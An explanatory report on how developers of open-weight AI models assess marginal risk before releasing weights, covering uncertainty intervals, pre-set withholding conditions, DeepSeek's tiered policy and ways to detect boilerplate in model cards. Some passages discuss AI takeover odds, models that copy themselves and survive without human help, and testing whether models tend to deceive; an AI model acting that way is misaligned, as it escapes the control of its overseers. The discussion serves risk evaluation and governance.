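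Only Reed and colleagues studied reports on dangerous capabilities, and all three models they covered were closed. The other samples consist mostly of ordinary performance results, where a wrong claim does less damage. Developers may take more care with safety tests, but the three reports from 2025 show little evidence of this.

### A useful statement and a generic disclaimer

Many documents could include a sentence like this: "Our evaluations have limitations and may not capture all real-world risks." It is true of every model, and it gives readers no idea whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low. A developer with the invented results above could write something much more helpful:

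> With refusals removed, our model solved 62 of 100 tasks and the best existing open-weight model solved 58 of the same 100. The 95% interval for the difference is −5 to +13 points. We decided before testing that a 5-point rise would matter, and we cannot rule one out. We tuned our model for three weeks and the other for one, which probably exaggerates our model's lead. No task included an active defender, so both models would probably do worse against a real company. We think it 70% likely that someone will publish a version scoring above 70% within six months.

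A critic can tune the older model for two more weeks and see whether the lead disappears. Another evaluator can add 400 tasks, and anyone can check the forecast after six months. The statement also gives the likely direction of each error that can't be included in the interval, which takes only a few words and is often the most useful information for a reader.

### Do numerical ranges give false precision?

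Some developers may prefer to leave ranges out, because numbers can make a rough estimate look scientific. This concern is partly justified. The interval from −5 to +13 covers only chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the models' answers, and a hurried reader could mistake it for the total uncertainty. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include the effect of the scoring software, which can be large. In one of Singh's tests, changing the software that extracts the final answer from a model's reply raised the model's score from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the replies were the same.

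A comparison can also have a narrow interval and still be wrong. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Reed and colleagues note that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when SecureBio used the harder version it recommends. The easier version may not have been able to distinguish the two models. If so, adding more questions of the same kind would only have made the tie look more certain.

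It is better to address these problems by labeling what the interval covers, rounding it to whole points, and putting the other errors next to it than by leaving it out. Without the interval, readers would still see 62% and 58%, but they would have no way to tell that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Ranges based on judgement need more caution. Forecasters overestimated by about a factor of five how many people with AI would complete the core tasks in the Hong trial. That is a good reason to distrust similar forecasts in a release document, especially if the forecaster works for the developer. Replacing the numbers with words wouldn't help, because "a moderate chance of success" would have been just as wrong and much harder to check.

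The objection is most convincing when a developer combines everything into a single figure, such as a 0.3% chance that the release leads to a major attack. To get that figure, the developer has to multiply a test score by guesses about how many attackers exist, what they would try and how well defenders would respond. If any guess could be wrong by a factor of ten, so could the result. Unless the developer has evidence for every guess, it should publish them separately, with a range for each, and leave out the combined figure.

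## Stating when the weights would be withheld

A developer with an inconclusive result, such as an interval from −5 to +13 points, still has to decide whether to publish the weights. If it sets its limit after seeing the result, it can make almost any result acceptable. Stating in advance when it would withhold the weights prevents this.

### What makes a condition real

"We would not release a model that posed unacceptable risks" is not much of a condition, since the developer can decide what counts as unacceptable after the tests. A condition that could stop a release needs a measurable trigger, a date before the results, a named decision-maker and a consequence. In the earlier example of criminals attacking companies that are slow to install updates, the developer might write:

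> We published this condition on March 1, before testing began. We will spend four weeks tuning a copy of the model with refusals removed, then test it on 500 recently fixed software flaws. If the upper limit of the 95% interval for its success rate is above 30%, we will not publish the weights. Our head of security, whose pay does not depend on the release, decides whether the result meets this condition. If it does, we will offer the model only through our own service for at least 90 days, then test again.

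The trigger uses the upper limit of the interval, so the developer has to show that the model's success rate is below 30%. With 500 flaws, the model passes if it builds working attacks for no more than 130 of them, or 26%. With only 50 flaws, it can succeed on no more than 9, or 18%, so the developer gains from testing more flaws. If the developer had promised to withhold the weights only when the lower limit was above 30%, it would gain from testing fewer. If the condition doesn't specify what happens after an inconclusive test, the developer still has to make the hardest decision later.

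The condition specifies four weeks of tuning because the developer could otherwise stay under 30% by stopping early. The date matters because anyone who already knows that a model scored 28% can find an argument for a limit of 30%. Publishing the condition also lets outsiders keep a copy.

The consequence has to reduce the risk the developer is worried about. A 90-day delay helps if most companies install their updates in that time, but it would do almost nothing about a biological threat if no defence was being developed.

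### Could any plausible result have stopped the release?

A condition can have all these parts and still have no effect if the model has no plausible chance of reaching the trigger. Readers can check this by comparing the trigger with other models' scores. In the ExploitBench results that Z.ai published for GLM-5.3, the older GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the best closed model scored 78.0%. If Z.ai had promised in advance to withhold the weights at 90%, no plausible result would have stopped the release. A trigger of 40% would have been well above GLM-5.2's score but achievable by a better model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, so that trigger would have required Z.ai to withhold the weights.

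A developer can make its condition for withholding the weights easier to judge by forecasting, before the tests, how likely the model is to meet it. If the forecast is 1% every time, the condition will rarely affect a release. If the developer forecasts 20% for each of ten models and none meets the condition, the forecasts could still be right, because accurate forecasts would produce that result about 11% of the time. After twenty such models, the figure falls to about 1%, and readers would have reason to suspect either the forecasts or the tests.

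### Relative, absolute and combined rules

A relative rule compares the new model with existing ones, for example by allowing a score no more than 5 points above the best open-weight model. An absolute rule sets a fixed danger level, such as a score of 60, whatever else is available. A developer can combine them in two ways. It can withhold the weights if the model fails either rule, or only if the model fails both. With these invented limits, the four rules give very different decisions:

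| Best open-weight model | New model | Relative rule | Absolute rule | Withhold if either fails | Withhold only if both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | Withhold | Release | Withhold | Release |
| 58 | 61 | Release | Withhold | Withhold | Release |
| 50 | 65 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| 70 | 70 | Release | Withhold | Withhold | Release |

Under the relative rule, a developer would withhold the model in the first row, although it is still below the danger level, but release the model in the second row, which crosses that level, because the increase is small. Under the absolute rule, it would withhold the model in the last row even though people can already download one that scores the same, so withholding it might achieve little. A developer that promises to "consider both marginal and absolute risk" has not said which rule it will follow, and the two rules give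 different results in three of the four cases.

Anthropic's policy for its closed models contains a well-known absolute threshold. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, quotes the policy's wording at the time. The threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic said it could not rule this out for Opus 4. It therefore put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, as the upper-limit trigger does.

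Crossing Anthropic's threshold calls for stricter safeguards rather than withholding the model. A developer of open-weight models that adopted this threshold would have fewer options, because safeguards on its servers don't apply when others run the weights themselves. The threshold is also partly relative, because "significantly help" implies a comparison with what the same people could do without the model, which depends on whether they already have other AI.

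### DeepSeek's policy of December 3, 2026

DeepSeek's risk management policy contains the most detailed rule that any developer has written for open weights, combining relative tiers with absolute limits. DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of the policy on December 3, about a week after Concordia AI published an outside assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek approves a model for its own website and API separately from the release of the weights, so it can withhold the weights and still sell access. Withholding them therefore costs the company less than abandoning the model would.

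*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), a Beijing News report, describes two groups of reference models: the strongest open-weight models, and the world's leading models that are available only through a controlled interface. DeepSeek compares each new model with both groups in every domain and assigns a tier for each domain. It doesn't use overall rankings because a model that trails on average could still lead in one dangerous area, as *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) explains.

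The fullest account of the tiers is 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the committee's approval is also necessary at L3:

| Tier | How the model compares in that domain | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
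| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis; mitigations, preferably ones that still work after release; testing without service safeguards; consideration of a staged release; committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis showing a recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line; committee approval |

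By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 would have been an L2 model for cyberattacks. On ExploitBench, it scored far above Kimi K3, an open-weight rival that scored 32.2%, and far below the best closed model. One test wouldn't be enough to set a tier, but the example shows that L2 covers a wide range, from models that barely match the best open-weight model to models that more than double its score.

The press accounts disagree about what DeepSeek compares. 程 describes an L1 model as having lower risk than the strongest open-weight model, Yicai Global writes of lower capabilities, and *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, refers to benchmark performance. Outsiders could check a tier based on capability by running their own tests, but a tier based on risk would also depend on DeepSeek's judgement of who might misuse the model and how.

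#### Testing and estimating the risk

DeepSeek first tests what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and then whether the available mitigations reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 reports that the company separates the first two tests because a model that can deceive people differs from one that also tends to. This distinction makes sense for loss of control, but it is less reassuring for misuse of open weights, because a user can change a model's tendencies by fine-tuning it.

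A model intended for open release must also go through the tests with its service safeguards turned off. 程 describes this as one of the conditions for L2, but TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and 观察者网 report that it applies to every open-weight candidate. Turning the safeguards off brings the tested model closer to what an attacker gets. However, the accounts mention only service safeguards, not refusal training, which is part of the weights. To test what a skilled attacker could use, DeepSeek would also need to remove the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

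After the tests, DeepSeek combines the results with a threat model and estimates the risk of each harm it has identified. According to 程, the estimate has to record five things:

- severity
- likelihood
- uncertainty and where it comes from
- marginal contribution, or what this release adds
- cumulative contribution

Few developers commit to recording the last of these, the one that would show a steady rise over many releases. However, none of the accounts describes how DeepSeek calculates it or a level at which the company would stop a release.

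#### The red lines and the safety margin

At L3, DeepSeek withholds the weights by default and can release them only if the red-line analysis finds a margin. 观察者网 reports that the company takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five kinds of red line across the four domains, defined by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability.

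The size of the margin is the weakest part of the rule. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full margin analyses. DeepSeek promises that the model card will confirm that it applied the policy, name the domains it covered, summarise the results and give its reasons for release, which is more than most model cards contain. But two experts could disagree about whether the margin for the same L3 model was sufficient, and outsiders might never see the analysis behind the decision.

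#### Who decides, and what follows

DeepSeek's AI ethics committee has to approve the release of weights at L2 and above. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. The policy names a decision-maker, but several members work on the products whose release they would be judging. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases. This separation helps keep the safety evaluations independent, but it does less for the independence of the committee's decision.

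If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) lists pausing the release, switching to a different version of the model and removing dangerous capabilities among the possible responses. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent also said recently that they would reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models. A developer that removes capabilities needs to repeat its tests on a fine-tuned copy, because further training might restore them.

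刘 doubts that companies will keep safety commitments they wrote themselves when these conflict with commercial interests. But the same article reports that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January, so companies do sometimes accept delays. Neither case involved giving up an open release, so both are only indirect evidence of what DeepSeek would do.

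#### The missing file

On December 4, the day after DeepSeek posted the policy, 观察者网 noticed that the file had disappeared from the company's website. It published screenshots of the page from both days and based its account of the text on copies users had saved. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the removal, and DeepSeek does not appear to have explained it or restored the file. ChinaTechNews later described the policy as current without mentioning the removal.

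DeepSeek may have taken the file down to correct a mistake, to revise the rules or to abandon them. Until it explains, outsiders can't be sure that the policy still applies. If DeepSeek publishes a new version only after testing its next model, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it set the conditions before seeing the results. They could at least check the saved copies to see what had changed.

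### Green, yellow and red zones

In the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, Tse and colleagues adopt the same red lines as DeepSeek and add yellow lines. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that the developer should strengthen its safety and security measures. The zone below the yellow line is green, the zone between the two lines is yellow, and the zone beyond the red line is red.

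A developer of a closed model in the yellow zone can monitor users more closely or restrict access, but these measures are mostly unavailable after an open release. A developer who withholds the weights can still release them later, whereas a release can't be undone, which is a good reason to withhold them after an inconclusive test. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

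DeepSeek's tiers and these zones can give conflicting answers about the same model. A model that matches the closed frontier on cyberattacks today is L3. If closed models improve over the next six months, it falls to L2. If another company then releases a stronger open-weight model, it falls to L1, and DeepSeek could now release it without a red-line analysis, even though it is no less dangerous than before. In the framework, the model's zone would change only if something about the danger changed, such as how well society could withstand an attack.

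The difference is greatest when someone else has already released an open-weight model that belongs in the red zone. DeepSeek's policy would rate a slightly weaker model L1, even if that model was also in the red zone. The L1 rating wouldn't prevent its release, though DeepSeek's general promise not to release models with unacceptable risk might. Defenders of the policy could answer that releasing the second model adds little risk once the first is available.

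### How small increases add up

That answer leads to the main objection to marginal-risk assessments. In an invented series, twelve developers release open-weight models one after another. Each has promised to add no more than 5% to the risk that exists when it releases its model, and each adds 4%. After *n* releases:

risk = starting risk × 1.04^n

| Release | Above the previous level | Above the start |
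|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4% | 4% |
| 3rd | 4% | 12% |
| 6th | 4% | 27% |
| 9th | 4% | 42% |
| 12th | 4% | 60% |

All twelve developers keep their promise and none of their assessments contains an error, yet the risk ends 60% above where it started. This happens because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so earlier increases don't count under the rule.

A single company could do this too, by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. A model that adds 12% to the risk would break the 5% limit, but three versions that each add 4% would not.

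### The case for the moving baseline

Defenders of the relative rule can reply that the baseline moves because the world has changed. By the time the twelfth developer decides, the first eleven models are already on people's computers, and withholding the twelfth won't remove them. The developer can prevent only the last 4% increase. This is a correct account of what one decision changes, but it doesn't show that the rise of about 54% from the first eleven releases is acceptable, and it doesn't excuse a developer that released several of the earlier models itself.

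Defences may also improve between releases. If better software updates and other measures cut the risk by 3% after each release, the risk after the twelve releases is only about 11% higher than at the start. If they cut it by 5% each time, the risk falls by about 13%. Open-weight models may have contributed to those defences, but a developer that relies on this argument has to show that the improvements are in use.

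The most practical reply is that withholding one model may only delay the harm. In the first invented example, an open-weight voice model led to 100 extra phone frauds a year. If a rival would release an equally good model three months later, withholding the first one would prevent about 25 frauds. Withholding an ordinary release, which doesn't beat the best earlier open-weight model, may prevent almost no harm.

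The argument that a rival will soon match the model is weakest for the few releases that do raise the baseline. A leading developer often can't point to such a rival. If it points to one anyway, that rival may be using the same argument about the developer, and each could then release a model that both would rather keep closed. The developer should therefore name the substitute it expects and say when it expects the release, so readers can check the forecast later.

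### Three ways to limit the total

One remedy is to measure every model against the tools available on a fixed reference date. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measured how much a model helps novices make known biological or chemical threats relative to the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Later AI releases can't raise such a baseline. If the twelve developers in the example had capped the total increase at 25% above the starting level, the sixth release would have failed.

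However, a fixed date becomes a worse guide to individual decisions over time. If one developer ignores the limit and releases a model that raises the risk by 60%, another developer's weaker model may still fail the test because it is 50% above the starting level of risk, although withholding it would prevent very little. Under a fixed date, the sixth developer may also have to withhold its model because of the risk the first five added, even though it added no more than any of them.

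An *absolute ceiling* has the same weakness once an open-weight model has passed it. Before then, unlike a relative rule, it can stop the release of the first model to pass it, when no substitute exists and withholding the weights matters most. Several companies can also share a ceiling more easily, since they don't need to agree on which rival was the best on a given day.

Under either limit, a developer could withhold fewer models needlessly by exempting those that are clearly no more useful to attackers than one already available. The developer would have to compare cost as well as test scores. DeepSeek's comparison of capabilities could put a weaker but much cheaper model in L1, even though the model's low price might allow attacks that nobody could afford before.

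The third remedy is a *cumulative estimate*, in which the developer reports both the increase over today's best open-weight model and the increase since a fixed date. In the example, the twelfth developer would report 4% and 60%. The first figure is the effect of its own decision, and the second shows governments how far the total has risen. Reporting them doesn't stop a release by itself. DeepSeek's policy requires an entry of this kind, but such entries would be much more useful if companies used the same starting date and published their results.

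A single developer can't reliably produce the cumulative estimate, because it depends on other companies' models and on defences across society. A government institute or an industry body would be better placed to maintain it. Developers could then agree that, once the estimate exceeds a stated total, any release that advances the open-weight frontier needs an outside review. This would combine the ceiling with the cumulative estimate and exempt most ordinary releases. Companies in several countries would have to join, and any company that stayed out could still raise the total.

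### When open release might reduce a larger risk

Under all these rules, only the harm from a release counts. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk. For example, some research on how models work requires direct access to their parameters, and outside experts can check a developer's claims more thoroughly when they have the weights.

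*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* takes this argument much further. The post estimates that releasing open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping such models closed behind good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a disaster. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and the post estimates that the releases would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average, so the 100,000 estimate implies an increase nearer 0.3 points or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. The post calls the 100,000 estimate very uncertain.

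A reader of the post calculated that epidemics have killed an average of 2.4 million people a year since 1900, so 100,000 more deaths would raise the expected annual toll by about 4%. A relative rule that allowed a 5% increase would therefore permit the release.

The author nevertheless thinks the benefits of releasing such models probably exceed the harm. Open weights help safety researchers outside the large AI companies and make the public more aware of what AI can do. In the author's view, both reduce the chance that humans later lose control of much more powerful systems. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, open release would offset a year of the estimated harm if it reduced expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

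The argument depends on whether open release reduces this risk, and by how much. Open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which the author thinks is probably harmful overall. If that harm even slightly outweighs the benefit to safety research, the conclusion reverses. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely would also have little reason to accept the deaths. The author acknowledges the harm and doesn't campaign for such releases. He or she describes a company that made one without an impartial outside decision as acting unilaterally and aggressively.

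A company could get some of the benefit without releasing the weights. The author accepts that the case for open release would be much weaker if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. A withholding condition could specify that if a model meets the trigger, the developer keeps the weights private but lets vetted outside researchers study and fine-tune the model on secure machines.

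The author would also oppose the open release of models that speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 1.5 times, models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, and probably models that significantly speed up research on new biological weapons. These thresholds are absolute, although the author would accept a large marginal risk below them. A developer that uses the author's argument to justify a release should first test for all three capabilities.

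## Telling substantive analysis from boilerplate

Two ten-page assessments can both have a heading for each of the five criteria, even if one reports tests of the developer's own model under each heading and the other contains only boilerplate. Boilerplate is text that could accompany almost any release because it doesn't depend on any finding about the model. To tell the two assessments apart, readers need a scale for each criterion and ways to test individual passages.

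### A scoring guide

The illustrative guide below scores each criterion from 0 to 3. It combines published criteria, including the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues and the STREAM standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested how consistently raters would apply it.

| Criterion | 0: absent | 1: asserted | 2: partly supported | 3: supported by evidence a reader can check |
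|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI baseline | No other AI model mentioned | Similar models exist, but no scores | Scores for named models, but with unequal elicitation or without the strongest open-weight rival | Scores for the strongest open-weight and closed models, with equal elicitation and published settings |
| Non-AI baseline | No mention of help without AI | The information is public, but no test shows how easily people find it | An expert score, a search exercise or an older trial of weaker models | A trial with a control arm, or a published trial of models at least as strong |
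| Threat model | No harm named | A domain only, such as cybersecurity | An actor and a harm, but not the step that stops the actor now | The whole route to harm, with evidence about the step that stops the actor and what the model changes there |
| Uncertainty | Bare scores | A general disclaimer | Intervals for single scores, or an account of elicitation | An interval for the difference between models, plus the likely direction of the errors it leaves out |
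| Withholding condition | None | A promise not to release an unsafe model | A measurable trigger, but no date, decision-maker or consequence | All four, published before the tests, with a trigger the model could plausibly reach |

These invented examples show what developers might write at the low and high ends of the scale. The low examples score 1 because a score of 0 means the document has nothing on the subject.

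| Criterion | Scores 1 | Scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI baseline | "Comparable models are already widely available." | "After three weeks' tuning each, our model solved 62 of 100 tasks, the best open-weight rival 58 and the best closed model 71." |
| Non-AI baseline | "Anyone can find this information online." | "In our trial of 500 novices, 12% succeeded with the model and 5% with web search alone." |
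| Threat model | "Bad actors could misuse the model for cyberattacks." | "Small extortion groups now wait a month for a working attack on a published flaw. Our model built one within a day for 41 of 50 flaws." |
| Uncertainty | "No evaluation can capture every risk." | "The 95% interval for the difference is −5 to +13 points, and the rival's settings probably exaggerate our lead." |
| Withholding condition | "We would never release an unsafe model." | "On March 1, before testing, we set a limit of 30%. Above it, our head of security would have kept the weights private for 90 days." |

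A sentence in the last column scores 3 only if the document also includes the evidence behind it. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) used a similar progression in *ES-Trace* to grade what the documents for 26 code-writing models disclose about ethical sourcing, including consent, wages and energy use. They asked five yes-or-no questions about each topic in each document. The first is whether the document mentions the topic, and the last is whether it provides something verifiable, such as a link or a quotable figure. The score is the number of yeses before the first no. A rater who is unsure whether to give a 2 or a 3 can use the last question to decide.

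Raters should score each domain separately, so that a good biology trial doesn't raise the score for a thin cyber analysis. The scores measure the quality of the analysis, so a document could score 3 on every criterion while showing that the release would be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues similarly warn that STREAM grades the quality of reporting, not the safety of the model.

### Why the scores shouldn't be added up

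Adding the five scores into a total out of 15 would hide whether a developer committed to act on its research. A document that scores 0 on the withholding condition and 3 on everything else gets 12 points. So does one that scores 3 on its AI baseline and withholding condition and 2 on the rest. The first developer's research is better but may have had no effect on its decision, while the second developer committed to act on its findings.

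Environmental reviewers have dealt with this problem for decades. A company that wants to build a road or a power station often has to publish an environmental statement, and like an AI developer, it is assessing a project it wants to go ahead. Norman Lee and Raymond Colley of the University of Manchester designed a method for grading these statements (Lee, Colley and colleagues, 1999). Reviewers grade the statement on narrow questions, use those grades to judge broader categories, then grade four main areas and finally the whole statement. They never simply average the grades, because one serious omission can outweigh several things done well. The method spread widely, and the EIA Training Resource Manual's *Procedures for Reviewing EIA Reports* (2002) builds on it.

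For marginal-risk assessments, the narrow questions would include whether the developer spent the same amount of time tuning both models. Publishing all five scores, with a sentence explaining each, is more useful than publishing any total.

### Four tests for boilerplate

The scores depend on raters recognising empty text, which is harder than it sounds when the text is fluent and technical. Four tests help.

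#### Swapping the name

The rater replaces the model's name with another model's and checks whether the sentence is still true. "We trained the model to refuse harmful requests and encourage responsible use" would be true of nearly every model from a large developer, while "The model solved 62 of 100 tasks" would almost certainly become false. The rater can also try the name of a much more dangerous model, since a reassuring sentence that is also true of that model can't be evidence of safety.

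US listed companies must describe the risks to their business, and in 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission warned them against boilerplate risk factors "that could apply to any company". *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how specific these descriptions were, using software to count names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, relative to the length of the text. Financial analysts were better able to assess a company's underlying risk when its disclosures were more specific.

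The same software could give raters a quick first look at a long model card, but specific text isn't always informative. "On March 3, our 14-person team met two biosecurity professors in Dublin" has a date, a number and a place, and would be false of any other model, but it contains nothing about risk. Some useful text, such as a description of how extortion groups work, would also be true of other models. The swap test is best kept for conclusions and for the reasons a developer gives for releasing the weights.

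#### Tracing each conclusion to a result

The rater lists the document's conclusions and writes beside each one the reported result that supports it, if there is one. Suppose that, of eight conclusions, four match a result, two match nothing, and two cite results about something else, such as a high refusal rate as proof that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. Half the conclusions are then unsupported, even though the document looks thoroughly supported on first reading.

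Raters have to decide how far beyond a model card to look for evidence. Xu and colleagues found that model cards averaged 1.77 out of 5 for disclosure, rising to 2.82 when they followed the cards' references to papers, datasets and other documents. The card for one version of the OLMo 2 model had nothing on emissions, but the technical paper gave a figure. However, some references led to evidence about a different model or version.

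McCaslin and colleagues count information only if it appears in the model report itself, because readers need the evidence in one place. That seems too strict for a developer that publishes a short card and a long paper on the same day. A reasonable compromise is to count a linked document if the assessment states the result and links to the source beside the claim, and the source covers the same version of the model.

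#### Reversing the result

The rater imagines that a test had come out the other way and checks which sentences of the conclusion would have to change. For example, a developer might write, "The model scored 31% on our biology test, which is consistent with our view that the risks are manageable." This is boilerplate, because the developer could have drawn the same conclusion from a score of 81%.

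To meet STREAM's minimum standard on this point, a developer must state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible outside party. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they graded met the minimum. The graders would accept a non-binding, indicative list of worrying results. A withholding condition goes further because it commits the developer to a consequence.

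#### Comparing the text with the last release

Software can easily find passages that a developer has copied from its previous assessment. If the attackers and their obstacles haven't changed, the developer has no reason to rewrite its threat model. A copied conclusion is more suspicious, especially after a large change to the model. For instance, a cyber conclusion carried over from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 would have been badly wrong. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change in training data, later training, architecture, tool use or release method, instead of defaulting to the earlier assessment.

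Existing studies suggest that developers have strong documentation habits. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. The safety sections of the model cards often relied on broad disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", and cards from the same developer tended to have similar text. A model's popularity had almost no relation to how much its card covered safety and governance.

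Xu and colleagues found that average disclosure scores for model cards within the same family differed by at most 0.65 points out of 5, while family averages ranged from 0.87 to 2.58. Neither study shows that developers copied their risk analyses. Two differently worded cards can get the same score, and a house style can make cards look alike even when the findings are new. To tell whether an analysis was copied, a rater still has to compare the two documents directly.

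These tests can also limit the scores. If a conclusion still holds after the name swap, or no result supports it, the criterion it supports should score no more than 1. The same limit should apply to a withholding condition that no plausible result could trigger. A comparison that the developer copied from an earlier release without rechecking it could score 2 at most.

### What existing indexes measure

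None of the best-known indexes that grade AI companies on safety was designed to judge marginal-risk analysis. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, none of which is called marginal risk. The closest indicators cover whether a company runs human uplift trials, how openly it describes its elicitation, and whether it protects safeguards from being fine-tuned away. A company could do well on all three without ever comparing a release with the open-weight models people already have.

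The index also grades companies rather than individual releases. Seven experts gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results. Z.ai got an F for risk assessment. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so that grade doesn't cover GLM-5.3 or the framework Z.ai later wrote with Concordia AI.

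SaferAI's method is more mechanical. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, divided among risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. These frameworks are standing policies, so a good one shows what a company has promised to do, not what it found when testing a particular model.

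The Future of Life Institute (2025) scores companies on whether they justify and document the risks they leave out, a criterion that would also work well for marginal-risk assessments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 10% on it, and Meta and xAI scored zero. The item is half of a category that makes up 40% of the risk identification score, which is 25% of the total, so a developer that ignored it would lose at most 5% of the total score.

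Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Like STREAM, it rewards disclosure, which raters need to judge a marginal-risk comparison but which doesn't make the comparison sound. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant because its four criteria are written for open-weight models.

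### When raters disagree

If two careful readers disagree about whether a document is substantive or boilerplate, its score depends on who read it. Raters should therefore work separately at first and publish how often they agreed.

In an invented case, two raters read 40 documents:

| | B: substantive | B: boilerplate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: substantive | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| A: boilerplate | 3 | 20 | 23 |
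| Total | 15 | 25 | 40 |

They agree on 32 of the 40, or 80%. But they would have agreed on many documents even if they had assigned the labels at random in the same proportions. The chance that both would say "substantive" is 17/40 × 15/40, or about 16%, and the chance that both would say "boilerplate" is 23/40 × 25/40, or about 36%. Together that makes about 52%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters achieved:

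kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, 0.58 is moderate agreement. With only 40 documents, the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.84.

Kappa matters most when nearly every document is of one kind. Suppose two raters both call 31 documents boilerplate and one substantive, but disagree on another eight, with each rater calling four of those substantive. They agree 80% of the time, but chance alone would give 78%, so kappa is only about 0.09. This means the raters share little sense of what a substantive document looks like.

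A weighted kappa is more suitable for scores from 0 to 3 because it treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a one-point gap counts one-ninth as much as a three-point gap. Xu and colleagues used this measure on 80 document-topic pairs that two people had scored independently. The two people gave identical scores 79% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.87. A language model matched the human scores 69% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.80, so AI may be useful for a first pass. Raters of marginal-risk assessments would probably agree less often, because deciding whether a developer tuned two models equally well is harder than finding an emissions figure.

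Disagreement between graders is useful if somebody acts on it. Before publishing STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two recent model reports with a near-final version, then used their feedback to clarify the wording. For most evaluations, Reed and colleagues had two analysts grade separately and record their reasons. All three authors then discussed the differences, settled a few by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Reed and colleagues did not publish an agreement statistic, and the Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate kappa, a standard measure of agreement, for either.

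Even a high kappa doesn't show that the raters are right, because two raters who are both impressed by long documents will agree closely with each other.

### Small developers and weak models

It is better to keep one scale for all developers and expect less of some releases. A four-person company that adapts an existing model for lawyers can't run a $1.9 million laboratory trial, and nobody would learn much if it did. But if raters score such companies more leniently, a score of 3 will mean different things for different developers.

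Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, explain how EU law judges whether a requirement is proportionate. It must be suitable (it achieves a legitimate aim at least to some degree) and necessary (no lighter requirement would work equally well), and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. They also point out that regulators have no established method for deciding when an AI evaluation meets these conditions.

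For the lawyers' model, a laboratory trial would fail the test of necessity, because a much cheaper comparison answers the question. The company could write:

> We trained an existing open-weight model further on court judgments. After we removed refusals from both models, ours did no better than the original on our cyber and biology tests, and the 95% intervals rule out a rise of more than 5 points. Both models need the same hardware. We would have withheld the weights if we had been unable to rule out such a rise.

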